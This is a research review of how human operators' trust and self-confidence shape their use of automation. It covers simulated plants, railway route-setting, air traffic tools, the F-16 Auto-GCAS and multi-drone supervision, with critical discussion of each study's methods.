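Lee and Moray asked operators to rate both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. The choice between automatic and manual control followed the difference between the two ratings, not trust alone. People tend to use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to work by hand when their self-confidence is higher.

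In this invented example, two operators trust a controller equally, and both lose 2 points of trust after a fault.

| | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 7 | 9 | −2 | Manual |
| Operator B | 7 | 4 | +3 | Automatic |
| Operator A after the fault | 5 | 9 | −4 | Manual |
| Operator B after the fault | 5 | 4 | +1 | Automatic |
| Operator B after manual practice | 5 | 7 | −2 | Manual |

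Someone who watched only their behaviour would wrongly conclude that A distrusts the machine, that B trusts it, and that neither cared about the fault. B eventually switches to manual control because practice has made B more confident, without any further loss of trust. That is a good decision only if B's skill has grown as much as B's confidence, so self-confidence needs calibrating as well as trust.

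In John Lee's second experiment, a time-series model based on trust and self-confidence explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in operators' use of the three controllers. These figures are high for behaviour, but the model also included each operator's bias, a steady leaning towards automatic or manual control. A third experiment, with different faults, gave similar results and showed that the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. An operator who leans strongly towards manual control might therefore work by hand even when their trust in the automation is slightly higher than their self-confidence.

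*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports the same relationship between automation use and the difference between trust and self-confidence, both in a simulated warehouse and in a task of detecting hostile ships. Making the warehouse task harder did not change how much people used the automation, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In the ship task, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels, and perceived workload also influenced it. The difference between trust and self-confidence is therefore an important influence on whether people use automation, but probably not the only one.

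### The plant three decades later

Muir had proposed that trust in a machine develops like trust in a close relationship. It would depend first on predictability (whether the machine behaves consistently), then on dependability (whether operators can count on it), and finally on faith (whether it will cope with situations that have not yet arisen). Muir and Moray found the opposite order, with faith first and predictability last.

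Jieun Lee tested this again with 12 male students, a larger group than the original one. They completed at least eight training sessions and had to reach 80% performance before they encountered the nine plants. Three later let the main vat run empty, which left nine students for the analysis. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each quality explained on its own.

| When the students answered | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
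|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After running the plant without faults | 69% | 90% | 52% |

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) found that dependability was the best predictor of trust every time, which matches neither Muir's order nor its reverse. An online atlas of replications lists the original study, *Trust in automation. Part II*, as having failed its only replication. That verdict fits the results on the order in which trust developed, but not those on the link between trust and use, which had the same direction in both studies.

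Dependability may have been so closely related to trust simply because the question about it asked how far the student could "count on the pump to do its job", which is almost the same as asking about trust. Jieun Lee translated the questions into Japanese, which may have made the two even more alike. Without a test of measurement invariance, it is hard to tell a change in how people trust machines from a change in what the questions mean.

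The students also spent 63.9% of their time in automatic mode, compared with 11.67% in the original experiment. Jieun Lee suggests that people in 2018 were more used to automation than people in the 1980s. Lee also suggests that the students found manual control difficult and lacked confidence in it, which fits the account based on trust minus self-confidence. In interviews, students said they expected the automatic mode to give them better scores.

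The statistical comparison makes this difference look more certain than it is. The reported effect size is over 23 standard deviations, but the calculation seems to use the averages for the nine plants, which were all about the same. The students varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points. Three of the nine students used only the automatic mode and three used only manual control, so a few different recruits could have changed the average a great deal. The experiments also differed in country and in the pump's default flow rate, and the flow rate may have made the faults harder to notice in Japan.

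In another experiment, with male and female engineering students, dependability was again the best predictor of trust at most stages. Faith became the best predictor when the students felt they understood how all the parts of the plant worked.

### From the plant to the road

Between the two Tsukuba experiments with the plant, Jieun Lee put 56 drivers, aged 19 to 75, in a driving simulator. The car steered, changed lanes and kept to a maximum of 80 km/h while the driver supervised. On the third of four drives, the automation gave five seconds' warning and then switched off on a bend, because of either fog or a malfunction. Half the drivers had received a detailed explanation of why this might happen.

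Average trust fell by about 3.6 points out of 100 after the failure, then rose by 6.2 points after a drive without problems. The fall was not statistically significant. Of the 36 drivers whose trust fell, 32 raised their rating again. The detailed explanation made no difference to the ratings overall. Because every driver experienced a failure, the final rise may partly reflect growing familiarity with the car.

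Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at most points, though faith was a better predictor for the less informed drivers after their practice drive. This confirmation is weaker than it seems because the thesis gives the same question for both. Unless that is a misprint, the difference between dependability and faith means little.

Because the experimenters had encouraged the drivers to use the automation, none of them tried to switch it off, so the experiment can't show whether trust minus self-confidence predicts what drivers do. The experiment is also a rare comparison of students with other people. The 36 students expressed slightly more distrust than the 20 other drivers, at 4.72 against 4.28 on a seven-point scale. But the other drivers were 26 years older on average and had far more driving experience, so the difference may have had nothing to do with being a student.

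### Delegating to an AI

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested the roles of trust and self-confidence with 240 US adults (average age 42). Participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task. On every trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

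In a model containing both ratings, rating the AI 10 points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating (coefficient +1.92), and 10 points more self-confidence with about 14% lower odds (coefficient −1.54). If people simply subtracted one rating from the other, the coefficients would be equal and opposite. Each has a standard error of more than 0.3, so the results are compatible with that.

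The effect had the same direction among a few people with a pump and among a much larger and older group with an AI assistant, although a belief about accuracy is not quite trust, and answering a question differs from running a plant. The size of the effect is harder to compare because the researchers measured different things.

Biswas and colleagues also found the inertia that Lee and Moray included in their equation. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction after each success or failure, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, requires.

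Their evidence that beliefs carry over from one task to the next is weaker. People who ended a task with 10 points more belief in the AI began the next with about 3 points more. But when the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the link shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. Most of the apparent carry-over may simply reflect that some people are more optimistic about AI than others. This check is not very sensitive, though, because each person changed tasks only twice. The random order of the tasks allows a fairer test, in which each additional 10 points of actual accuracy in one task (such as grammar) raised expectations for the next (such as travel) by only about 0.9 points.

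### From nine students to a profession

If each of nine people rates a machine dozens of times, researchers can learn a lot about how trust changes within those people after a fault, but much less about how common a pattern is. Three of the nine Tsukuba students used only manual control. Even if the nine had been a random sample of all operators, the true share who use only manual control could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 70%.

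A larger group of students would narrow that range, but students would still differ from professional operators. The Tsukuba students knew nobody could get hurt, and they faced no penalty or bonus for their performance. Professional operators have years of training, answer for their mistakes and often have to follow rules about when to use the automation. Where rules determine the mode, the difference between trust and self-confidence may predict how closely operators watch or how readily they complain, but it cannot predict which mode they use.

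Where professionals do have a choice, the same rule could lead them to behave differently from students. Skilled operators may be more confident in themselves, and would then use the machine less at the same level of trust. Experience could also make them trust it more, which would cancel the difference. Experiments with the simulated plant cannot show which effect is stronger, so researchers have had to study professionals in working control rooms.

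## Railway signallers and automatic route setting

Railway signallers work alongside automation for whole shifts and can overrule it at almost any moment. Each controls the trains in one area from a workstation of screens. Before a train can proceed, the signaller or a computer must set its route by moving the points and clearing the signals ahead. A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any route that conflicts with another train's. The signaller or computer must also regulate the traffic by choosing the order of trains at junctions to keep delays small.

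Since the late 1980s, some British control centres have had Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which can route every timetabled train when nothing goes wrong. It looks up each approaching train in the timetable and sets its route. If two trains need the same piece of track, it compares their delays and other factors, such as the class of train, and gives one priority.

*Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) quotes a signaller in London on how automatic route setting (ARS) can go wrong. A late freight train carrying a thousand tons or more reaches a junction as several express passenger trains approach. ARS gives a train more priority the later it runs, so it sends the freight train across first and the passenger trains have to brake. Signallers also consider how fast each train can move and what will happen further down the line. A signaller who wants the passenger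 trains to go first has to step in before ARS sets the freight train's route.

### Ninety minutes at the workstation

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, tested whether signallers who trusted ARS less also left less of the work to it. They made 24 observations at eight workstations, two in each of four control centres: York, Liverpool Street in London, Ashford and Tyneside. York had a reputation for low use of ARS and Liverpool Street for high use. Three signallers happened to be on duty for two observations, so 21 people took part, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS.

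Each observation ran from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m. Every five seconds, a researcher recorded whether the signaller was monitoring the screens, intervening with the trackerball or keyboard, planning, communicating or having "quiet time", such as chatting or making tea. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 22% in quiet time and 9% intervening, but intervention ranged from 1% to 19%. Only one signaller chose not to use ARS.

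Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers compared each signaller with the others at the same workstation and classed eight as low interveners, six as medium and five as high. They left out repeat observations and two observations with significant disruption. They also grouped the signallers in a similar way for monitoring and quiet time.

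The averages below cover all 21 signallers and come from Balfe's thesis, which reports the same observations. The last column shows whether low and high interveners gave significantly different answers.

| Statement | Average | Did the groups differ? |
|---|---|---|
| ARS performs well in normal conditions | 4.57 | No |
| ARS is always available | 4.14 | No |
| I understand how ARS works | 4.10 | Yes |
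| I can rely on ARS to function as it should | 3.33 | Yes |
| I understand why ARS makes its decisions | 3.10 | Yes |
| ARS gives explicit information on what it intends to do | 3.05 | Yes |
| I can count on ARS to do its job | 3.00 | No |
| I trust ARS | 2.90 | Yes |
| I can predict ARS from moment to moment | 2.90 | No |
| ARS is as competent as a signaller | 2.29 | No |
| ARS performs well in disrupted conditions | 1.67 | No |

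Wherever the groups differed, the signallers who intervened less had a better opinion of ARS. They were also less likely to call it very unpredictable, and more likely to feel certain that it would cope with a situation even when they had no reason to expect it to.

### Understanding against reliability

Balfe and colleagues expected reliability and competence to matter most, based on laboratory work, much of it with the simulated dairy plant. The groups differed on only one of the six statements about those qualities, but on two of the three about understanding. The researchers conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. The groups did not differ even on the statement about counting on ARS to do its job, although a nearly identical question was usually the best predictor of trust in the Japanese replications.

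The Japanese studies related each quality to people's trust ratings. Balfe and colleagues instead related it to how long signallers spent intervening, and did not directly test whether signallers who understood ARS better also trusted it more.

The evidence for ranking understanding above reliability is also thin. The difference between low and high interveners, calculated from the published test results, was about 1.6 standard deviations for understanding how ARS works and 1.4 for being able to rely on it. With 13 people in the comparison, those figures are too close to rank. The researchers tested 19 statements on each of three activities, and nine of the 57 comparisons were significant, when about three would be expected by chance. That suggests a real pattern, but none of the individual differences would remain significant after the usual correction for testing so many statements.

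A more basic problem is that experimenters varied how well the simulated plant's pump worked, while the signallers all had a mechanically reliable system. The signaller study can therefore help explain why people differ in their use of one system, but it cannot show how their trust would change if that system began to fail.

This does not fully explain the result for competence. Balfe suggests that signallers may have held similar views of ARS's competence. They agreed about its competence in normal conditions, but their ratings of its competence during disruption, or compared with their own, varied about as much as their ratings of understanding. Those opinions may have had little effect because most of the observations took place when trains were running smoothly.

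### Reliable but hard to predict

To find out why signallers intervened, Balfe interviewed eight signallers and two former signallers with long experience of ARS, and analysed eight videos of earlier interviews. One signaller described what looked like the same situation on two successive days. On the first day ARS held a late train back, and on the second it let the train go first. The signaller assumed there was a reason but could not tell what it was.

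ARS follows fixed rules, so it should make the same decision whenever its inputs are the same. But its decisions depend on weights that programmers set separately for each workstation, and on small differences in the positions and delays of trains. Six signallers in the observation study disagreed that ARS always makes the same decision in the same circumstances, probably because they were judging by the circumstances they could see.

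Signallers can query ARS for its planned route setting for a train, but it recalculates every ten seconds, so the answer may soon be out of date. One signaller checked why ARS was holding a freight train and found that it was waiting for another train. Thirty seconds later, ARS set the freight train's route anyway. Signallers receive no standard training on ARS. They are trained to run a workstation without it and learn to use it from colleagues and experience.

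When they are unsure what ARS will do, signallers usually block the move they don't want. They can take one train out of the system and route it by hand, or switch ARS off for part of their area. Most often they place a "reminder", an on-screen marker that stops anyone, including ARS, from setting a particular route. This is risky because reminders are meant to protect broken-down trains and people working on the track. One signaller worried that colleagues who constantly placed and removed reminders to manage traffic would eventually remove one that was protecting somebody.

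Signallers can also learn to predict ARS without understanding it. One signaller knew that ARS regularly let certain empty trains into a depot ahead of the train that was due first, but did not know why. In Lee and See's terms, this is knowledge of performance without knowledge of process. It can help a signaller prevent a familiar mistake, but is little help in a new situation.

The most enthusiastic signaller worked with the least advanced version of ARS, which followed the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts. The signaller said, "You know what's coming". This is only one person's opinion, but it fits the idea that operators can trust a simple system more than a more advanced one if they can predict what the simple system will do next.

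### Why signallers use a system they do not fully trust

On average, signallers thought ARS was less competent than they were and were neutral about trusting it. Operators of the simulated plant tended to decide whether to use automation by comparing their trust in it with their self-confidence. If signallers had relied on that comparison alone, many would probably have switched ARS off, but nearly all left it on.

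One reason is that signallers could let ARS handle the routine trains and intervene for the few that worried them. Another is the work it saves. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson measured this in *Impact of Automation*, a simulator experiment with six experienced London signallers. Each spent half an hour with ARS, half an hour with a simpler system that sent trains along fixed paths, and half an hour setting every route by hand. Halfway through each session, the experimenters closed a busy platform.

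| | ARS | Fixed paths | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 1 to 9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Performance against the timetable | 85% | 82% | 75% |

Workload with ARS roughly doubled after the platform closed, from 1.8 to 3.7, as signallers placed reminders and routed trains around the closure. It was still lower than with either alternative. The simpler system achieved most of the improvement in performance, and its score did not differ significantly from that of ARS, though six people are too few to show that the two are equally good.

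Managers can also affect use. Signallers in Edinburgh preferred to work without ARS, but their managers insisted that they leave it on. Balfe reports that the signallers gradually became better at using it and then seemed to prefer it, and that better programming and timetable data probably helped. Signallers elsewhere could switch ARS off but had no say in which system their centre used, and they found it slow and expensive to get its faults corrected.

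### What the signaller study leaves open

Because nobody varied how well the signallers understood ARS, it is unclear whether understanding it made them more willing to leave it alone, or whether leaving it alone let them see more of its decisions and learn from them. Signallers who liked ARS may also have given favourable answers to every question. The questionnaire measured how well signallers thought they understood the system, which may have differed from how well they actually did.

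The researchers counted interventions as disuse, but a signaller may be right to stop ARS from sending a slow freight train ahead of several expresses. Without knowing which interventions were necessary, it is impossible to tell whether the signallers who rarely intervened had well-calibrated trust or too much of it. The measure was also unstable, as one signaller intervened far more in one observation than in another at the same workstation, although both reportedly ran smoothly.

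It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other safety-critical work. The interlocking, which signallers told Balfe they trusted completely, stops ARS from setting an unsafe route, so a bad decision by ARS usually causes a delay rather than a collision. Operators whose automation has no such safeguard might care much more about how often it is wrong.

### Air traffic controllers and new tools

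Research on air traffic controllers, who also keep vehicles apart and manage their order, partly supports the signaller findings. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms and talked to 12 of them and to instructors. The controllers use software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts it showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at ruling them out. Another thought that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" but took extra care in situations where its output had misled them before.

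These controllers trusted an imperfect tool because they knew where it was weak. They learned some of this from colleagues, since they work in regular teams that share tips and develop their own ways of using the equipment. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, a later report from the same research, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) found that controllers draw on more than an understanding of how a tool works. Controllers also remember unusual cases, check one tool against another, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone. Like the signaller study, this research was observational, and it did not measure how much each of these contributes to trust.

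Competence matters more clearly in the preliminary findings of *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that control simulated traffic. Controllers watched two types of agent, with displays that showed how the agents made decisions. Seeing this was essential for trust, but the controllers also had to be able to make sense of the decisions in a live setting and judge the agents' actions professionally competent. Familiarity may explain the difference from the signallers, who had worked with ARS for at least five years and already knew that it worked well in normal conditions. The controllers still had to find out whether the agents were competent.

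A new railway system could help separate understanding automation from being able to predict it. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a German pilot project in which software recommends what train dispatchers should do when trains conflict. Dispatchers can see a recommendation before anyone acts on it, so unlike British signallers, they do not have to guess what the software will do next. But they may not know the reason for the recommendation, especially during the stressful periods with many conflicts, when the software is mainly meant to be used.

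## Fighter pilots, collision avoidance and drones

Signallers usually have time to stop ARS from making a decision they dislike, but F-16 pilots have very little time to overrule the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes the controls when the aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground. Researchers have studied its test pilots, its engineers and pilots in ordinary squadrons, so it is one of the few automated systems for which we can compare several professional groups.

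### How Auto-GCAS takes control

The US Air Force and its partners, including NASA, spent three decades developing Auto-GCAS to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots can lose their sense of which way is up, become absorbed in another task or faint during a hard turn. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, who might be unconscious or too disoriented to respond correctly. Niedober, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that a 2006 Air Force study found that adding many such warning systems had not reduced the rate of these crashes.

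Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

Pilots get a visual warning before a recovery. When the system detects a possible collision, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the sides of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. They move towards each other and meet as the recovery begins, so an attentive pilot can pull up before then. Pilots can also switch the whole system off.

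The designers set three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The order makes sense because pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and it would then save few of them. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past.

### The nuisance budget

To follow the second rule, the designers needed to know when a pilot would consider a recovery too early. They had test pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped the designers judge whether each pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

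Based on these results, a recovery counts as a nuisance if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. Those 1.5 seconds are the nuisance budget.

Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the height an aircraft needs depends on how it is flying. Here is a rough calculation for two dives at 200 metres per second, assuming constant speed and ignoring the time it takes to roll level and build up to 5 g.

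| | 30° dive | 60° dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before the last moment | 150 m | 260 m |
| Height lost during the 5-g pull-up | 130 m | 480 m |
| Height at which the nuisance budget begins | 280 m | 740 m |

With a limit of 740 metres for every dive, the system would have taken over in the shallower one about six seconds before the last moment, four times as early as it should have. With a limit of 280 metres, it would have acted too late to save the aircraft in the steeper one. A limit in seconds works for both because the calculation of the last moment already accounts for speed, dive angle and what the aircraft can do. For the same reason, Niedober and colleagues expect the limit to apply to other aircraft.

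The 1.5-second budget also limits the total error the system can allow for. Its map, sensors and prediction of the pull-up are never exact, so it has to start the pull-up a little early to be safe.

A warning cannot fit into the time budget, because even a pilot who knows what is happening needs at least two seconds to reliably start a proper recovery. A useful warning therefore has to come at least half a second before the budget begins. Niedober and colleagues conclude that any warning system will produce nuisance warnings and that designers have to automate the recovery.

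The chevrons complicate this conclusion because they appear before the 1.5-second limit and many pilots like them. Pilots may tolerate early information they are free to ignore much better than an alarm they must respond to or a computer that takes the controls.

### Test pilots and engineers

Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots, 14 men and one woman aged 28 to 65, for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. All had flown with Auto-GCAS, and their median experience with it was 2.5 years. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) comes from the same research project and reports on 15 test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California.

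The pilots' trust depended mainly on whether the system avoided false alarms. They said it did not pull up any sooner than they would have. Its reliability in tests also mattered, as did the chevrons and its use of a manoeuvre they knew from training. Some trusted the system more even before flying with it because they thought highly of the people who built it.

These are the reasons pilots gave. No group of pilots used a version with more false alarms or without chevrons for comparison, so the interviews can show which features pilots valued but not how much each one changed their trust.

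Eleven pilots also marked their first and latest levels of trust on a graph, where a diagonal line showed trust that exactly matched the system's capability. Most started below the line and moved close to it, but on average they ended slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues call this healthy scepticism, which test pilots learn as part of their job. However, the pilots judged the system's capability themselves, so a pilot who overestimated it and trusted it accordingly would still have been on the line.

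The interviews gave some early signs of misuse. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one had already felt more comfortable flying lower with it. Some feared that others would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could get. Pilots who tested whether the system worked as designed typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

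There were also signs of possible disuse. Several pilots said that Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. This fits the finding from the simulated dairy plant that people with high self-confidence tend to prefer manual control. False rumours added to the problem, including one that the system had failed to prevent a crash, when the aircraft had not been fitted with it.

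The engineers did not fly, but their attitude was similar to that of the test pilots. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 of them, aged 26 to 59, and interviewed 12. The engineers said their final trust came from test data and their first impressions had little effect on it. They also ended slightly below the line on the same graph.

Both groups also stated the highest level of automation they would accept in Auto-GCAS, on a scale from 1 to 10. Eighty percent of the engineers and 65% of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Niedober and colleagues take this as evidence that the engineers understood what pilots needed. But Auto-GCAS already worked at roughly level 7, and both groups had helped to develop or test it. Their answers may show approval of a familiar system more than a general willingness to let a computer take over.

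Some test pilots thought that younger pilots, and pilots from more hierarchical countries, would accept Auto-GCAS more easily. All 15 pilots in Koltai and colleagues' sample were born in the United States, and the researchers could not recruit foreign pilots, so the claim about other countries is only an opinion.

### Operational pilots over three years

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to operational F-16s in 2014. From 2015 to 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed pilots who had not helped develop it. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a presentation about work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises three years of results.

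| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Varied, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high in almost everyone |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it switched off, and others switched it off for certain kinds of formation flying. Pilots trusted the system more if they saw more benefit in it or thought it performed well. Their trust was also related to their general beliefs about whether automation is perfect. The good reputation of the system's testers also helped build trust.

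The turning point in the second year was a recovery that saved a student pilot and that other pilots could watch on video. By the third year the video was famous, and the system had also saved a student and instructor flying together. Pilots also knew the recovery better by then because they had practised a related function that let them start it themselves.

The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. If so, about two-thirds of the pilots in the third year trusted Auto-GCAS highly even though it had never taken over for them, so much of their trust must have come from training, practice and other pilots' stories. The test pilots' rumours spread in the same way as these stories but reduced trust.

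The operational pilots' experience is a reason to qualify what the test pilots said about false alarms. A new kind of nuisance worried the operational pilots in the second year, but their trust kept rising. By the third year they could understand and predict the nuisance, and they knew a fix was coming. False alarms may damage trust less when pilots know the cause, much as signallers who understood ARS tended to intervene less.

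Saves, training and experience all increased together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the rise in trust. The samples also shrank. If pilots who disliked the system were less likely to take part in later years, the rise would look bigger than it was.

Pilots also began to use the chevrons for strafing, diving towards a target on the ground and firing their guns. This is close to what some test pilots had feared, but it isn't necessarily misuse. Pilots might dive lower because they have the chevrons, or they might use them to see that they are already too low and need to pull up. Records of how low pilots flew with and without the chevrons would help to show which effect they have.

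*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (Richardson, Truong and Choi, 2019) used survey answers from 142 operational F-16 pilots to test a standard model of why people accept new technology. In this model, people who find a system easy to use tend to think it more useful, and people who think it useful tend to use it. The link between usefulness and use was strong, and the link between ease of use and usefulness was moderate.

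This fits what Lyons reports about perceived benefits, but may not independently confirm it. Lyons's first survey also had 142 respondents, so the two analyses may use the same answers. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether pilots used Auto-GCAS because they thought it useful or came to think it useful by flying with it.

Test and operational pilots repeatedly mentioned good performance, chevrons that made the system predictable, and familiarity with the manoeuvre. The engineers also emphasised performance but judged it from data. The clearest difference was in the level of trust. Experienced test pilots said their trust was almost calibrated, while operational pilots started with doubts and took about three years to lose most of them.

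### Novice and experienced pilots

Flight experience might also affect trust, since a pilot with few hours has less skill to compare with the machine's. In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), Lyons, Ho and colleagues divided F-16 pilots by flight hours. They expected novices to report higher trust and more potential for complacency. Novices reported more potential for complacency, but the two groups reported equal trust.

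A researcher who measured only trust would have found no difference between the groups and might have given both the same training. Novices may need more teaching about the roughly 2% of crashes that the designers did not expect Auto-GCAS to prevent, or about the danger of flying lower because the aircraft has the system.

But people with a high potential for complacency do not always behave complacently. In the study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See describe, such people detected more failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Novices may also have been more willing than experienced pilots to admit a weakness. They were novices only by the standards of fighter pilots, so we can infer little from the result about people who have never flown.

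### When one faulty aid lowers trust in the others

Auto-GCAS is a single system, but pilots will increasingly supervise several machines at once, which raises the question of whether a failure in one should lower their trust in the others. Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, where people judge each aid on its own record, from system-wide trust, where they judge the aids as a group and one unreliable aid lowers trust in reliable ones. This drop in trust is called the pull-down effect, or contagion.

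Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* describes an early experiment in which 36 people watched two gauges while tracking a moving target, as if they were flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid with its own level of reliability. In Keller and Rice's 2010 study, the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and an unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one beside it.

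With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system, so it was not unreasonable to treat its errors as a sign of wider trouble. Later experiments therefore used more. The effect also appeared with four gauges, and again in an experiment with eight in which only one aid was faulty, at 70% reliability. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms had a stronger pull-down effect than missed failures, as Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

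Rice and colleagues then tested the effect in two online surveys in the United States. In the first, 94 people imagined a flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen. In the second, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, some with a faulty low-fuel light. In both surveys, people who read about a failure also trusted the other devices less.

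The reported effects are large, but they overstate how much distrust spread to other devices because they include the loss of trust in the device that failed. The participants also knew nothing about the autopilot or the brakes except that they belonged to the same aircraft or car as the device that failed. A faulty part can be a reasonable clue that the owner neglects maintenance, but someone who has watched the autopilot work for years would need that clue less.

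Rice and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs regardless of characteristics such as age, sex and income. The only characteristic that predicted it was how negatively people felt when automated devices failed. But they looked for predictors among only 49 people in the first survey and 61 in the second, too few to rule out modest differences between groups. They also acknowledge that trained operators, such as pilots, might react differently.

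*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes a more realistic experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets by themselves, and software labelled the vehicles they photographed as friendly or enemy. All four drones were always right for some students, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Students could look at each photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without checking.

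Half the students learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response. When one drone was faulty, these students trusted each drone according to its reliability, but their decisions still showed some pull-down. The other students trusted all four drones about equally and checked each drone's labels about equally often.

Equal trust in the four drones does not prove that distrust had spread. The uninformed students may not have known which drone was making the mistakes, just as students at Tsukuba could not tell control faults from display faults. If so, the remedy is better information about the fault. People who know which aid is faulty and still distrust the others may need a different kind of training.

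*System-Wide Trust* (2022) raises the related question of what people regard as one system. It asked how similar and how closely related people thought the crew members and automated components in the study were. The answer probably matters a good deal, because at the simulated dairy plant distrust spread between two functions of one pump but not to an independent component.

### Thirteen fighter pilots and four drones

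The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots command groups of drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, so it needs to know whether distrust spreads. In May 2026, the manufacturer General Atomics announced a test in which an F-35 teamed up with one of its drones (*F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested the pull-down effect on 13 experienced fighter pilots, both active and retired. Dolan (2024) reports the results in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, and Mator and Piper describe the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*.

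Each pilot sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and flew six missions with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone fell behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error, after which a controller told them about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, they chose one drone to attack a ground target and rated their trust in the drones and the mental effort of using them.

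The pilots distinguished the faulty drone from the others, and their trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. The faulty drone also took more mental effort. Some missions used two types of drone, "Snake" and "Lion". The researchers thought this might help pilots judge the drones separately, but it made no significant difference.

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. With 13 pilots who each experience both conditions, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in trust only if the average change is at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the pilots' individual changes.

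Suppose a faulty drone lowers pilots' trust in the other drones by an average of half a point on a seven-point scale, and the standard deviation of the pilots' changes is one point. An experiment with 13 pilots would find a significant drop only about four times in ten. If the standard deviation were half a point, the same drop would be easy to detect.

Each pilot made 24 observations of drones, for a total of 312. Repeated ratings make each pilot's average more precise, so a smaller drop can be detected, but they provide little evidence about how other pilots would react. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large pull-down effect in this task, but not against a moderate one.

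A second problem is that the pilots differed from Shaw's students in much more than expertise.

| | Shaw's students | Fighter pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 161 | 13 |
| Equipment | Desktop computer | Cockpit simulator |
| Fault | One drone mislabelled 30% of its targets | One drone fell behind, then corrected itself |
| Information about the fault | Only half received accuracy rates and feedback | Pilots spotted it or heard about it from a controller |
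| Trust in the reliable drones | Similar to trust in the faulty one, unless students had information | No significant drop |

The pilots' task made it much easier to know which drone was at fault. The informed students had the same advantage, and they also trusted each system separately. Falling behind for a while may also seem like a minor problem with one aircraft, while repeated errors in recognising targets could suggest a flaw in software that all the drones share.

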